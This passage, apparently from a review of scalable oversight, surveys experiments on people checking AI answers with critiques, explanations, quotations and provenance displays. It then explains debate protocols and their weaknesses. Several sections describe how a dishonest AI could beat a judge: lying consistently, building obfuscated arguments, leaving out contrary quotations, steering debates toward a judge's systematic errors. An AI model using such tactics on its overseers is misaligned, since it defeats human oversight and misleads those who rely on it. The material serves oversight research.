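Participants in Study 1 spent about seven minutes on a typical question and had no sources outside the chat to check the model's claims. Study 2 gave participants more time and web access. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers in the UK, who each worked through 48 questions over several weeks for $17.50 a question. For each question, participants gave a probability, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and adjusted their probability. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without using AI, and gave a final probability. GPT-4's answers were again right 75% of the time. This was a form of open consultancy, because GPT-4 chose which answer to defend, but participants could not question it.

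Half the participants also received six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help people check its own answer. For a Lojban translation, one question was about the exact meaning of a particular word.

The guidance didn't improve accuracy. People who received it were right 73% of the time and the others 74%, a difference small enough to be chance. Participants did about 1,700 hours of research in total and ended up about as accurate as if they had accepted every answer without checking. In the first wave of 67 people, the guided group did slightly but significantly worse. The gap disappeared in the second wave, after the researchers rewrote the instructions and began paying an extra $15 for each correct answer.

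Poor guidance may be part of the explanation. Experts judged that only 39% of the research questions for the twelve problems GPT-4 got wrong were likely to point a non-expert in a useful direction. Guided participants moved just as far towards GPT-4's wrong answers as the others did, but less far towards its right ones. Better research questions, or software that finds the sources itself, might help more.

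More worryingly, doing the research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when that answer was wrong. Many found nothing that contradicted the answer and took that as support for it. One participant, who had researched a question on evidence law and chosen the wrong option, wrote, "I saw no reasoning that pointed to Option B being the correct answer."

Becoming more confident in a wrong answer is not always a mistake. Suppose that 20 minutes of searching turns up a contradiction 40% of the time when the AI is wrong, and 5% of the time when it is right. If a search finds nothing, the odds that the AI is right should rise by a factor of 0.95 ÷ 0.60, or about 1.6. An unbiased searcher will therefore become more confident in six out of ten wrong answers. In the other four, she will find a contradiction, and her odds should fall to an eighth of what they were. On the logarithmic scale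 that Recchia and colleagues used, her odds should fall by an average of more than 40% across the ten wrong answers. Their participants' odds rose on average, which suggests that participants gave too much weight to the evidence they found, missed its significance, or both.

Recchia and colleagues think the participants showed confirmation bias, and the participants' notes fit that explanation. But people with no legal training may also misread a legal source without any such bias. To test these explanations separately, researchers could have one group study a question after seeing the AI's wrong answer and another study it without seeing any answer, then compare how often each group is wrong.

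In Study 2, ten people researched the same 48 questions without seeing an AI answer and averaged a surprisingly high 73%. GPT-4's answers, which were right three times in four, apparently added almost nothing to what people could find on their own. Two of the ten scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people in the main experiment, while another two scored 50% and 58%. The group is too small for firm conclusions, and the researchers did not assign people to it at random. Still, the choice of overseer may matter more than either of these aids.

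### Newer models and other overseers

The models in these studies date from 2023 or earlier, and GPT-3.5 contradicted itself often enough for an attentive layperson to notice. Questioning may also have worked partly by making the model reason for longer. Recchia and colleagues had GPT-3.5 imitate each participant's style of questioning on 72 new questions. Its accuracy rose from 75% to 84.9% when it imitated one participant who had held especially long conversations. The researchers attributed the gain to the model having more steps in which to correct itself. Newer models often reason at length before they answer, so questioning them probably helps less in this way.

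Better models don't necessarily leave users better informed. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in the UK short descriptions of medical situations and asked what might be wrong and what to do about it. Some could consult GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, all more recent than GPT-3.5, and the others used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly web searches. The models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time when researchers gave them the full descriptions. People using the same models named one less than 34.5% of the time, significantly less often than people without them. The two groups were about equally good at choosing what to do next, such as staying at home or calling an ambulance.

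In 16 of 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the participant's first message left out information the model needed. A layperson, unlike a doctor, may not know which symptoms to mention. The models still named a relevant condition in about two-thirds to three-quarters of conversations, but participants were poor at picking it out. Of the conditions they finally listed, 39% were right, compared with 34% of all those the models suggested. One participant tested the model by holding back a piece of information and later using it to check the model's suggestions.

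People still follow newer models when the models are wrong. Wharton Executive Education (2026) describes an experiment by Shaw and Nave, who gave people reasoning problems and a chatbot secretly programmed to answer some of them wrongly. Compared with people working alone, those who consulted the chatbot were 25 percentage points more accurate when it was right and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* reports another experiment, in which the researchers deliberately chose a model that usually got the questions wrong. People scored 27% without the model and 9% with it. Paying them for correct answers raised their score with the model to only 16%.

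These results don't settle how well a regulator with a month to spare would do. Most participants were members of the public or freelancers, working for minutes on questions that had no consequences for them. A regulator can ask for test data, learn some of the field, and return to the model with what she finds. The questions in Recchia's studies had two options, one of them certainly right, so nobody had to notice that an answer left something out. Having to notice omissions could make a real overseer's job harder. A more accurate model could also make it harder, because someone who has seen it be right 19 times in a row has little reason to look hard at the twentieth answer.

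Deception is the largest gap. In Study 1, people caught errors largely by getting the model to contradict itself, and Recchia and colleagues doubt that this would work on a model that can lie consistently. It would also fail on an honest model that is consistently mistaken, because the model would give the same wrong answer however often the user cleared the conversation and asked again.

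## Do critiques, explanations and displayed sources help?

If questioning a model doesn't expose its errors, a user can ask a second model to look for flaws in its answer. The critique could be especially useful for finding omissions, because the user might not otherwise know what to look up. For example, a critique of the answer that recommends cisplatin without mentioning kidneys might be that the drug can harm weak kidneys and that this patient has them. Someone with no medical training could then check the first claim in a drug reference and the second in the patient's notes.

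She could also ask for an explanation, which argues that the answer is right or wrong. Or she could ask only for evidence, such as quotations from web pages, and judge the answer herself. In experiments, these aids' effects on people's judgement have differed most when the AI was wrong.

### Critiques, real and invented

In *Self-critiquing Models for Assisting Human Evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) had models criticise summaries of longer texts by pointing out inaccuracies and important omissions. According to *FindTheFlaws*, these critiques helped people find about 50% more flaws. But anyone who can read the original text can check a summary against it, whereas non-experts can rarely check a specialist claim just by reading a source.

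Two years later, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, described CriticGPT, an OpenAI model that looks for errors in computer code. Contractors planted subtle bugs in AI-written code so that the model could learn from known flaws. According to Jain and colleagues, CriticGPT did better than individual people, but people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone. The work also showed that a critic listing more problems catches more of the real ones but invents more too.

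Invented flaws matter most when the answers are usually right. Suppose an AI system gives 1,000 answers, of which 50 are wrong. A critic finds the flaw in 45 of the wrong answers, but also invents a flaw in 95 of the 950 correct ones. About two-thirds of its objections are false. A user who rejects every answer the critic objects to will be right 90% of the time, compared with 95% if she accepts every answer. The critic helps her only if she can tell real flaws from invented ones. Training a critic to persuade a weak judge may make the invented flaws more convincing.

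Researchers need answers with known flaws to measure how good critics are, and *FindTheFlaws* supplies them for medicine, mathematics, science, coding and Lojban. Its science questions come from GPQA's Diamond set. For each, experts prepared a sound solution and a flawed one, and tried to make the flaw subtle enough to fool a non-expert with web access. Models are tested on detecting whether a solution is flawed and on identifying the flaw, which is often harder. On the science questions, the best of the 2025 models tested found the first error in 69% of the flawed solutions.

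Experts can miss flaws too. The medical set consists mostly of exam questions that GPT-4 had answered wrongly. Doctors working alone accepted 92% of its sound answers but rejected only 44% of the flawed ones, even though they could search the web and typically spent about half an hour on each question. They correctly described the flaw in 34% of the flawed answers, compared with 80% for the best model. Many of the doctors practised in Britain and the questions came from American exam material, which may have put them at a slight disadvantage. Still, a good AI critic can evidently find medical errors that doctors miss.

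A critique can also reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. The coding set includes 648 arguments by GPT-4 that correctly state whether a program works, and programmers found problems in the reasoning of 323 of them. The best model could say what was wrong with these 323 arguments only 40% of the time. Human programmers managed 26%, though they often disagreed about what the problem was. If a critic rightly warns a non-expert that a program is broken but names a bug that isn't there, she may look for that bug, find nothing and conclude that the program works.

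### Ruling on one objection at a time

*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proposes making the judge's job easier by asking her to decide only whether one specific objection to an answer is valid, not whether the whole answer is right. A judge who can't check a 50-page proof may still be able to check whether a particular counterexample contradicts one of its steps.

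The test of the method covered eight AI models and 44 areas of mathematics. One model writes a question and its answer, and the other models try to show that the answer is wrong or the question ambiguous. If any succeeds, the question is dropped. Otherwise the other models answer it, and the model that wrote the question accepts each answer or raises an objection. The two models can argue about the objection for up to five turns each. A panel of the remaining models then votes, and a human judge rules if the panel isn't unanimous.

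A critic can also object that a crucial step is missing or too obscure to check. If the judge agrees, the answer fails, even if its conclusion is true. This rule helps non-experts because it makes the answerer responsible for being clear.

The people who ruled on 61 claims in the experiment all had a master's degree or PhD in mathematics or computer science and could consult AI models, so the experiment did not test lay judges. Marro and colleagues used weak models to find out whether a less capable judge could cope. GPT-3.5 answered only 15.7% of the questions correctly, but 95.3% of its verdicts on critiques matched those of the far stronger GPT-5.4. This agreement may be less impressive than it looks, because the panel upheld 566 objections to answers, rejected 10 and passed 44 on to people. A judge who upheld every objection without reading it would also have agreed with the panel most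 of the time. The rankings of the eight models barely changed when weak models replaced the human judges, but there were too few human rulings for the replacement to make much difference.

An answer has a real flaw if a competent judge upholds an objection to it, but an answer that survives every objection may still be wrong. Marro and colleagues had GPT-5.4 compare pairs of surviving answers to the same question, and it found contradictions in 160 of 3,779 pairs, so at least one answer in each of those pairs was wrong. Contradictions were much rarer between the strongest models, at 0.4% or less. But this test would miss errors that two strong models share, because their answers wouldn't contradict each other.

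The method also lets a flawed answer pass if the critic names the wrong flaw, because the judge must then reject the objection. A regulator deciding whether a reactor valve will hold could use it to find reasons for refusing approval. If no objection succeeds, her confidence should depend on how capable the critics were and how hard they looked. The method also requires errors that show up in a short excerpt, as they often do in mathematics and code. A forecast or a judgement about acceptable risk may contain no single step that anyone can prove wrong.

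### When the explanation is wrong

An explanation is quicker to use than a critique or a set of sources because it already provides a conclusion based on the evidence. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, measured what people gain and lose by relying on one. They recruited 80 people online and asked each to judge 20 claims as true or false. Other people had written the claims from Wikipedia to fool readers, and half were true. Some participants saw only the claim, some also saw ten relevant paragraphs from Wikipedia, and some saw the claim with ChatGPT's explanation of why it was true or false. ChatGPT was given the same ten paragraphs and was right about 78% of the claims.

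| What people saw | Accuracy on all claims | Where ChatGPT was right | Where ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 59% | 61% | 49% |
| Claim and Wikipedia paragraphs | 73% | 79% | 54% |
| Claim and ChatGPT's explanation | 74% | 87% | 35% |

People who read ChatGPT's explanation took about one minute per claim, and those who read the paragraphs took two and a half. Their overall accuracy was almost the same. But when ChatGPT was wrong, people who read its explanation did much worse than people who had no help.

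Neither group reached the deference baseline, the 78% accuracy they would have had by always agreeing with ChatGPT. For every 100 claims, the people reading explanations caught about eight of ChatGPT's 22 errors but rejected about ten of its 78 correct answers.

Participants often said an explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted Wikipedia, even if the quotation or reasoning was wrong. Others said they knew nothing about the topic, so they trusted ChatGPT. Participants spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones, which suggests that the wrong ones did not make them suspicious.

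Si and colleagues tried two remedies. One was to show an argument for each side. One true claim in the study was that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune, which has more than 13 moons. The argument against it was that proposals for future missions were evidence of a second visit and that the planet's 14 known moons contradicted "more than 13". A careful reader can see that both points are bad without knowing any astronomy. Seeing both sides made people less likely to follow ChatGPT's mistakes, as it had in Recchia's first study, but no more accurate overall than people who read only the Wikipedia paragraphs. The other remedy was to show the explanation alongside the paragraphs, which worked no better than showing the paragraphs alone.

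ChatGPT has improved a great deal since 2023, so a newer model's explanations would be wrong less often, and people who follow them would be more accurate. That alone would not make people better at noticing the remaining errors, which may well be more convincing.

As Jain and colleagues note, *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro and colleagues, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, found that people and AI together were more likely to beat the better of the two alone where people were better at the task than the AI, or where the AI did only part of the task. This suggests having the AI search for evidence and a person judge it, instead of having the AI do the whole task by giving a verdict with an explanation.

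### Sending the AI's doubtful cases to people

Jain and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, tried to find the cases where people were better than the AI, and then to give people only the kind of help that improved their judgement. People and the AI checked 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot had given to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. A typical claim, from an answer about why some lakes are green, was that phosphorus and nitrogen "act as fertilizers for algae".

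Their AI checker broke each sentence into separate claims, searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. It did this 50 times per sentence. The researchers discarded attempts with formatting errors and took the majority verdict of the rest. The confidence score was the percentage of those remaining attempts that agreed with the majority. These scores were a fairly good guide to how often the checker was right.

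The researchers handed people the 280 sentences on which the checker's confidence was 62% or lower. The checker got about 169 of these right (60.5%), and a majority vote of raters got about 200 right (71.3%). Replacing its verdicts with theirs therefore added about 30 correct verdicts, or

(280 ÷ 1,918) × (71.3 − 60.5) ≈ 1.6 percentage points,

which accounts for the rise in overall accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%. The gain was small because people handled only 15% of the sentences. On the other 1,638, the checker was right about 92% of the time, and sending all of those to people as well would have lowered the total.

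Jain and colleagues chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences on which they measured the gain, so the gain would probably be a little smaller on new sentences, although any cut-off below 74% also produced some improvement. The method also can't find errors that the checker is confident about, of which there were about 125 among the 1,638 sentences.

### Evidence without a verdict

In the next experiments, one group of raters had no help, and nine groups each saw a different combination of the checker's search results, selected quotations, reasoning, verdicts and confidence scores. The groups averaged 72 people. The table gives individual raters' accuracy on the 280 doubtful sentences for three of the groups. The 45% figure is calculated from the other figures in its row.

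| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | Where the checker was right | Where the checker was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

Search results and quotations were the only help that significantly improved overall accuracy. They helped when the checker was right and did no harm when it was wrong. Adding the checker's reasoning and verdicts led people to accept more of its correct answers, but also many more of its errors. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the two displays, so the experiment doesn't prove that people are more accurate without the reasoning and verdicts.

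Raters over-relied in this way when they saw the overall verdict with either the reasoning or a confidence score. The verdict alone had a smaller effect, which was not quite statistically significant. One likely reason is that a verdict gives people something to copy, and reasons or a number make copying it seem justified. The confidence scores were all low on these sentences, which should have warned raters. But a rater who reads "low (60%)" beside "accurate" also learns that the checker is more likely right than wrong, so agreeing may seem sensible if she isn't sure herself.

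On these sentences it usually wasn't. Suppose a rater is right 67% of the time and the checker 60%, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the odds that the rater is right are

(0.67 × 0.40) : (0.33 × 0.60), or about 4:3.

She would therefore do better to keep her own answer unless she had seen evidence against it. Most raters could not know this, because nobody had told them that people were better than the checker on the particular sentences they were seeing. The researchers warned them several times that the AI's output could be misleading and offered a bonus for accuracy, but neither prevented the problem.

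The quotations may have been harmless because they were often relevant even when the checker drew the wrong conclusion from them. Software confirmed that each one came word for word from a search result. Selecting them apparently mattered, because raters who saw only the unfiltered search results took the longest and scored 68.7%, hardly better than raters with no help. Another group saw two complete outputs, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it wasn't. This group scored 64.9% and may have ignored the text, which was twice as long as any other display.

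An AI that selects quotations can still mislead people by leaving out the ones that contradict it. The researchers trained the checker in this study to search for evidence on both sides, so the results don't show that quotations from a deceptive system would be harmless. They also don't show that quotations would help much with a claim that takes specialist knowledge to interpret. A non-expert can easily see that a gardening website supports a sentence about fertilisers, but may not be able to tell whether a clinical trial supports a sentence about a drug.

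### Why the help stopped working

Jain and colleagues collected more ratings from people who saw the quotations, to measure how the quotations affected the whole system. On the doubtful sentences, individual raters now scored 75.1% and the majority vote scored 84.5%. With these majority votes in place of the checker's verdicts, the whole system was 91.3% accurate, compared with 89.3% when the raters had no help.

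But some of these raters had taken part in the earlier experiments, while the 89.3% came from the first round, so the two-point difference may reflect practice as well as quotations. A later round suggests that practice was important. In that round, unaided raters scored 82.7% on the full set, up from 75.1%. On the doubtful sentences they scored 74.1%, almost as well as the raters who had seen quotations.

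In that later round, quotations no longer made a significant difference. Overall accuracy was 90.3% when doubtful sentences went to unaided raters and 90.5% when those raters were shown quotations. The full display, with reasoning, verdicts and confidence scores, now made individual raters less accurate. They scored 70.0% on the doubtful sentences, about four points below raters with no help.

Practised raters had probably learned to find good evidence themselves, so the quotations added little. The checker's verdicts had not improved, and a rater who was now right three times out of four had more to lose by copying a checker that was right three times out of five. An organisation that tests an aid on new staff and then keeps using it for years could make its staff less accurate without noticing.

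The most dependable gains came from sending people the right cases and combining several people's votes. In the round with quotations, voting raised accuracy on the doubtful sentences by more than nine points. A regulator working alone cannot benefit from voting, and can use the checker's confidence scores only if someone has already tested them against known answers.

### Showing how a number was calculated

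Quotations are little use for checking a figure that an AI system has calculated from a company's own data, because no web page contains it. In *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots*, Law, Li and colleagues (2026) present a display that links each such figure to its analytic provenance, meaning the steps and intermediate results that produced it. Graph-based tools similarly link the claims in an argument to their evidence.

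In one example, a product manager asks a chatbot where an online shop is losing customers. It replies that 31.3% of South African mobile users leave between putting an item in the cart and starting to pay. The manager can't tell whether this means 31.3% of all those users or only of those who used the cart. When she hovers over the number, a panel shows that the chatbot selected South African visits on mobile devices, found that 67.3% of them reached the cart and 36% the checkout, and subtracted one from the other. Without reading any code, she can work out that the figure is a share of all these visits, and that about 47% (31.3 ÷ 67.3) of the people who put something in the cart left before starting to pay.

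Law and colleagues tested the display in two experiments, each with 90 people whose jobs involved data analysis. Participants rated how accurate ten statements seemed, from −3 (very inaccurate) to +3 (very accurate). A third saw only the statements, a third also saw the computer code behind them, and a third saw the steps in a panel. In the first experiment, every statement was true. The average rating was 0.93 without an explanation, 2.44 with code and 2.55 with the panel. Both explanations made people more confident in the statements, but a persuasive explanation of a false statement might have done the same.

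The second experiment included four false statements. One gave a ratio as "over 2,000 times" when it had been correctly calculated as 1,844. Another was that email brought in about 45% of visits by people aged 45 to 70, but the calculation had left out the age filter and covered everyone.

| | No explanation | Code | Panel showing the steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating of true statements | 1.11 | 2.40 | 2.79 |
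| Average rating of false statements | 1.63 | 0.03 | −2.17 |

Without an explanation, people rated the false statements as slightly more accurate than the true ones. With the panel, they clearly told the two apart. This looks like a much better result than any in the fact-checking studies, but people also saw a verdict that was always right, because the system marked every false statement in red and highlighted the discrepancy in the panel. In Jain's experiments, the harm came from wrong verdicts. Law and colleagues also measured how accurate the statements seemed and did not test whether people made better decisions with them.

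The panel could be especially helpful with omissions, because a reader who knows that a figure should cover only people aged 45 to 70 can look for the step that applies this limit and see that it is missing. Testing whether people would notice this on their own would require repeating the experiment without the red marks. The group that saw code had no red marks, and more than half of its members had little or no programming experience. On average, the group rated the false statements as neither accurate nor inaccurate.

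## How is debate meant to let a weaker judge check stronger experts?

A critique can be as wrong as the answer it attacks. If one model objects that cisplatin would harm a patient's kidneys, another might reply that her last kidney test was normal, and the first might point out that the test is two years old. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed supervising AI systems through debates like this. They hoped that two systems with opposite interests would keep exposing each other's errors until the remaining disagreement was one a layperson could judge.

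Both debaters see a question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. The judge reads the exchange and decides which debater wins and which loses. The judge may be instructed to reward whoever said "the most useful true thing". The systems train by debating many times, and if training works, they learn that false answers lose. A user can then ask for an answer without holding a debate.

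In one of the paper's examples, Alice and Bob debate where someone should go on holiday, with Alice arguing for Alaska and Bob for Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. If Alice then suggests Hawaii, she loses, because she has given up on Alaska. The judge may change her mind after each statement, but she never has to compare every destination. She only has to follow one line of argument, in which two strong opponents each make what they think is their strongest argument.

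The proposal depends on the hypothesis that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show whether this is true in a given setting. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes questions on which the hypothesis fails. The true answer may need a more complicated argument than the false one, or the judge may side with whoever spoke last. A dishonest debater can also make plausible points that take so long to rebut that the judge loses patience and goes with her first impression.

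### Halving a dispute over 1,024 entries

Suppose Alice says the 1,024 entries in a ledger add up to 50,000, but Bob gets 49,900. The judge has time to look up only one entry.

Alice must first give separate totals for the first 512 entries and the last 512. The judge checks that these add up to 50,000. Since the true total is lower, at least one of Alice's two figures must be wrong, and Bob picks out a wrong one. Alice then splits that half into two groups of 256, and they continue in the same way. Ten rounds of halving reduce the 1,024 entries to one. Alice says this entry is 140. The judge looks it up and finds 40, so Bob wins.

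The judge has done ten additions and looked up one number. If Alice had told the truth, all her figures would have been correct, whichever half Bob challenged. Doubling the number of entries adds only one round, so a ledger with about a million entries would take 20 rounds.

### What the complexity theorem covers

Irving and colleagues' main theorem generalises this example. It concerns a judge who works in polynomial time, meaning her work grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as its square or cube. On her own, she can solve only fairly easy problems. If one expert shows her a solution, she can also deal with problems whose solutions are easy to check, such as finding the factors of 8,051.

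With two debaters who play perfectly, the judge can get the right answer to any problem in a much broader class called PSPACE. It contains the problems a computer could solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if it needed an astronomical amount of time. One example is counting the prime numbers below some enormous number. The debaters repeatedly halve the range until the judge only has to check whether a single number is prime.

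The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge follows her procedure without mistakes. She must also be able to trust what she looks up. If Alice could forge the last entry, the debate over the ledger would be worthless. Irving and colleagues call the theorem an analogy and don't expect real AI systems to solve every problem in PSPACE. The judge also needs some ability of her own, such as addition. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* credits Irving and Askell (2019) with the idea that debate helps only judges above some minimum level of ability.

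The paper's one experiment doesn't show that debate works as the theorem describes. The judge was an image classifier that had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time with randomly chosen pixels and 88.9% when two debaters chose them. *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* reports a later version of the experiment, in which debate barely beat a method that combined the judge's verdicts on many random selections of pixels. The opponent seemed to help mainly by making it harder for a debater to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

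### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Bob could say which half of the ledger was wrong because he had added up all the entries. Suppose instead that each entry is a laboratory measurement that takes a week to repeat. Bob knows from a separate meter that the total should be 49,900, but he doesn't know which entry is wrong, and Alice may not know either. He has to guess in every round, and his chance of guessing right ten times in a row is 1 in 1,024. The debate will almost always end at a correct entry, so the judge will declare Alice the winner.

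Beth Barnes described the obfuscated arguments problem in 2020. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) explain in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* that a dishonest debater can easily produce an argument that the opponent cannot easily refute. The debater could build a long argument for a false conclusion, containing an error that even the debater couldn't find. The opponent can only insist that there is an error somewhere, which could be said just as easily about a sound argument. The judge can't reject all long arguments, because some true claims need them.

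The problem doesn't contradict the 2018 theorem, because a debater with unlimited computing power would find the error. Real debaters have limits, so researchers looked for rules that would still let an honest one win.

Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed doubly-efficient debate in 2023. Alice works through a complete procedure for answering the question and writes down every step. Bob can carry out the same procedure, so he can find a step she got wrong, and the judge checks that step. This works if the debaters can complete the whole procedure, but it is often too long. If a claim rests on 99 sub-claims, each of those on 99 more, and each of those on another 99, the bottom level has 970,299 claims. A human would have to answer only one question, but the debaters would have to work through every claim, which Li and colleagues consider infeasible in most cases.

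The same three researchers tried a different approach in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). One debater, the prover, splits the claim into parts. The other, the estimator, gives each part a probability of being true, but doesn't have to say which part is false. The prover then picks a part whose probability she says is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that part.

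Suppose the prover offers an argument with 1,024 steps, all of which must be right. The estimator can't find an error but gives each step a 99.9% chance of being right. If errors are independent, the whole argument has only a 36% chance of being right. To win, the prover has to show that a particular estimate is wrong, which is difficult if she doesn't know where the error is either.

However, if the estimator had given 99.99% instead, the argument's chance of being right would have been 90%. Hardly anyone could tell which estimate is better for a given step. The method therefore assumes that the claim has a stable argument, one whose conclusion doesn't change when the estimates change slightly. Even then, it guarantees honesty only on average over many questions, so some false answers may go undetected. The estimator's best strategy may also depend in complicated ways on what the prover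 does.

### How many parts must be false?

Li and colleagues' version, published in October 2026, removes these last two weaknesses. Alice splits her claim into parts and says which are true. Bob can object that her conclusion depends too heavily on small errors, and if he is right, she loses immediately. Otherwise he uses a formula to pick a part at random, and the debate continues on that part. He doesn't need to know which parts are false, because if enough of them are, a random choice has a fair chance of finding one.

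For example, suppose Alice says that most of the 99 published papers on a question support her claim, and she names 66 that do. If fewer than half really support it, at least 17 of her 66 don't, so Bob has about a 1 in 4 chance of finding one of these by checking a paper at random. If she had named only 50, a single false one would overturn her majority, and Bob's chance of finding it could be as low as 1 in 50. The table applies the same reasoning to other claims.

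| The claim is true if | Alice says | If the claim is false, at least | Bob's chance of picking a false part |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 99 welds are sound | All 99 are sound | 1 of 99 is faulty | 1% |
| Most of 99 papers support it | 50 support it | 1 of 50 doesn't | 2% |
| Most of 99 papers support it | 66 support it | 17 of 66 don't | 26% |
| Two of three pumps work | All three work | 2 of 3 are broken | 67% |

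Li and colleagues measure an argument's fragility with a number called fractional block sensitivity, written ρ. Bob's chance of picking a false part is at least 1/ρ, so ρ is about 4 for the 66 papers and 99 for the welds. The debate may have to go through several levels before it reaches something a human can judge. With d levels, Bob's chance of catching a lie in one run is at least

1 ÷ ρ^d.

With three levels and ρ = 4, a single debate has a 1 in 64 chance of catching a false claim. Repeating the debate about 190 times would catch a false claim 95% of the time, which is far less work than checking 970,299 claims. An honest Alice always wins, whatever Bob does. An honest Bob can use the same simple procedure against any opponent, and the guarantee covers every individual question.

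Li and colleagues consider the limit on sensitivity natural, because they think one should be suspicious of an argument that relies on fuzzy judgements at every step and fails if any of them is wrong. But many safety claims have this form. A pressure vessel may hold only if every weld holds, and Bob does worst on claims like that. Engineers can help by building in spare parts, as with the pumps, so that several things must go wrong before the system fails.

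No set of rules can avoid the limit if the debaters and the judge can learn about human judgement only by asking questions. Li and colleagues prove that, for an argument with three levels and a sensitivity of at least 4 throughout, any method that is right 95% of the time needs at least 58 answers. The proof assumes that the questions at the bottom level are all different. Needing fewer answers would require some knowledge of how the answers relate to one another or how people reach them.

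### How much must the judge read?

Human judges have limited time, so Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (*Debate is efficient with your time*, 2026) worked out how much of a debate a judge must read, at minimum, to always reach the right verdict. They call this the debate query complexity and measure it in bits (single 0s or 1s).

Their main technique would make the ledger debate even shorter. Alice writes down all 1,023 additions that lead to her total, and Bob names one that is wrong. The judge reads only Bob's choice, the two numbers Alice added and her result. If a computation consists of m elementary steps on single bits, the judge needs at most

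log₂(m) + 3

bits, which is about 23 for a million steps. Most of these simply tell her where to look.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the number of bits the judge must read grows only with the logarithm of the question's length for every problem that debate can solve efficiently. They give a figure of about 20 bits for a question a million bits long, but this is the minimum when every bit of the question matters, and harder problems can take more. For instance, if checking the answer takes a trillion elementary steps, their formula gives 43 bits.

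These results assume debaters with unlimited computing power, so Bob always finds the error. It is an open question whether the judge's work stays so small when the debaters' computing power is limited. In the example with three levels and a sensitivity of 4, each of the 190 runs could end with a question for a human. Unlike reading one bit, answering those questions may also take considerable expertise, for example to decide whether a paper's statistics are sound.

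### Steering the judge towards her own mistakes

All these theorems assume that the judge's answers are correct. Suppose the judge reads 99% of the ledger correctly, but always mistakes one clerk's handwritten 1 for a 7. One of that clerk's entries is 10, so Alice claims a total that would be right if the entry were 70. Bob, who is honest, leads the debate to that entry, but the judge reads it as 70 and rules for Alice. The judge's 99% accuracy offers little protection, because Alice can choose to lie about an entry the judge misreads.

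Judge hacking means winning a judge's approval by exploiting her errors instead of by being right. Voudouris (2026) argues in *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?* that debaters can steer arguments towards a judge's cognitive blind spots. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists limited attention, cognitive biases, flawed reasoning and moral blind spots among the sources of systematic human error.

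Another proposal from the institute, *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, assumes that the judge is wrong on at most a small share of questions, ε, but that nobody knows which ones. It would let Bob replace the judge's answers on up to that share of questions with anything he likes, so Alice wins only if her argument would survive any set of errors of that size. With ε at 1%, Bob could change ten entries in the ledger, so Alice couldn't defend an exact total. She could still defend a claim that most entries are above 20, if the majority is large enough to survive ten changes.

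It is unclear which questions ε should cover. People may make few mistakes on the questions they normally meet but get most of the very strange ones that trained debaters bring them wrong. A commenter also asked how anyone could measure ε without knowing the right answers. The respondent suggested that larger teams of experts could check some answers. Alternatively, developers could raise ε until the system stopped making useful progress and then lower it a little, though the respondent conceded that this option "isn't amazing".

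Voudouris suggests using a jury instead of one judge. If nine jurors are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right 90% of the time. But if a debater finds a question on which the jurors share a bias, and each is right only 30% of the time, the majority is right just 10% of the time, and a larger jury would do even worse.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) discuss a later paper in which Voudouris, Witte and Akata argue that diverse juries may reduce judge hacking. Voudouris and colleagues also stress that good average accuracy isn't enough, because a jury must judge well even on the worst questions a debater can lead it to. AI models may make poor jurors because they tend to make the same mistakes. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best jury of three AI models was 89.61% accurate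 at judging whether answers were correct, compared with 89.55% for the best single model.

### Can a judge check a claim without learning a secret?

A debate also reveals information to the judge, who in the ledger debate sees one entry and a series of subtotals. This could matter if the ledger contains medical data or trade secrets. In *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) asked whether someone could verify an AI system's claim without learning anything about the confidential data behind it. Cryptographers can already do this for ordinary computations with zero-knowledge proofs. Chiesa and colleagues studied claims that also depend on something outside the computation, such as a doctor's judgement or a laboratory test.

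A proof from October 2026 shows that no method can reliably check every claim about a secret while always keeping the secret hidden. Suppose a drug company says it has a molecule that passes every test, but won't reveal the structure. A dishonest company could pick a random structure, invent perfect test results for it and send exactly the messages an honest company would send if those results were real. A potential partner can detect the fraud only by having a laboratory test that molecule, and for that she needs its structure. Any method that reliably catches such fraud must therefore sometimes reveal the structure, even if she has far more time to check the claim than the tests would take.

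Debate doesn't solve the problem, because the dishonest debater can disclose the structure if both debaters know it, and the impossibility proof still applies if only the honest one does. But the proof treats test results as random, so it doesn't rule out private checks of particular claims whose results follow a known pattern.

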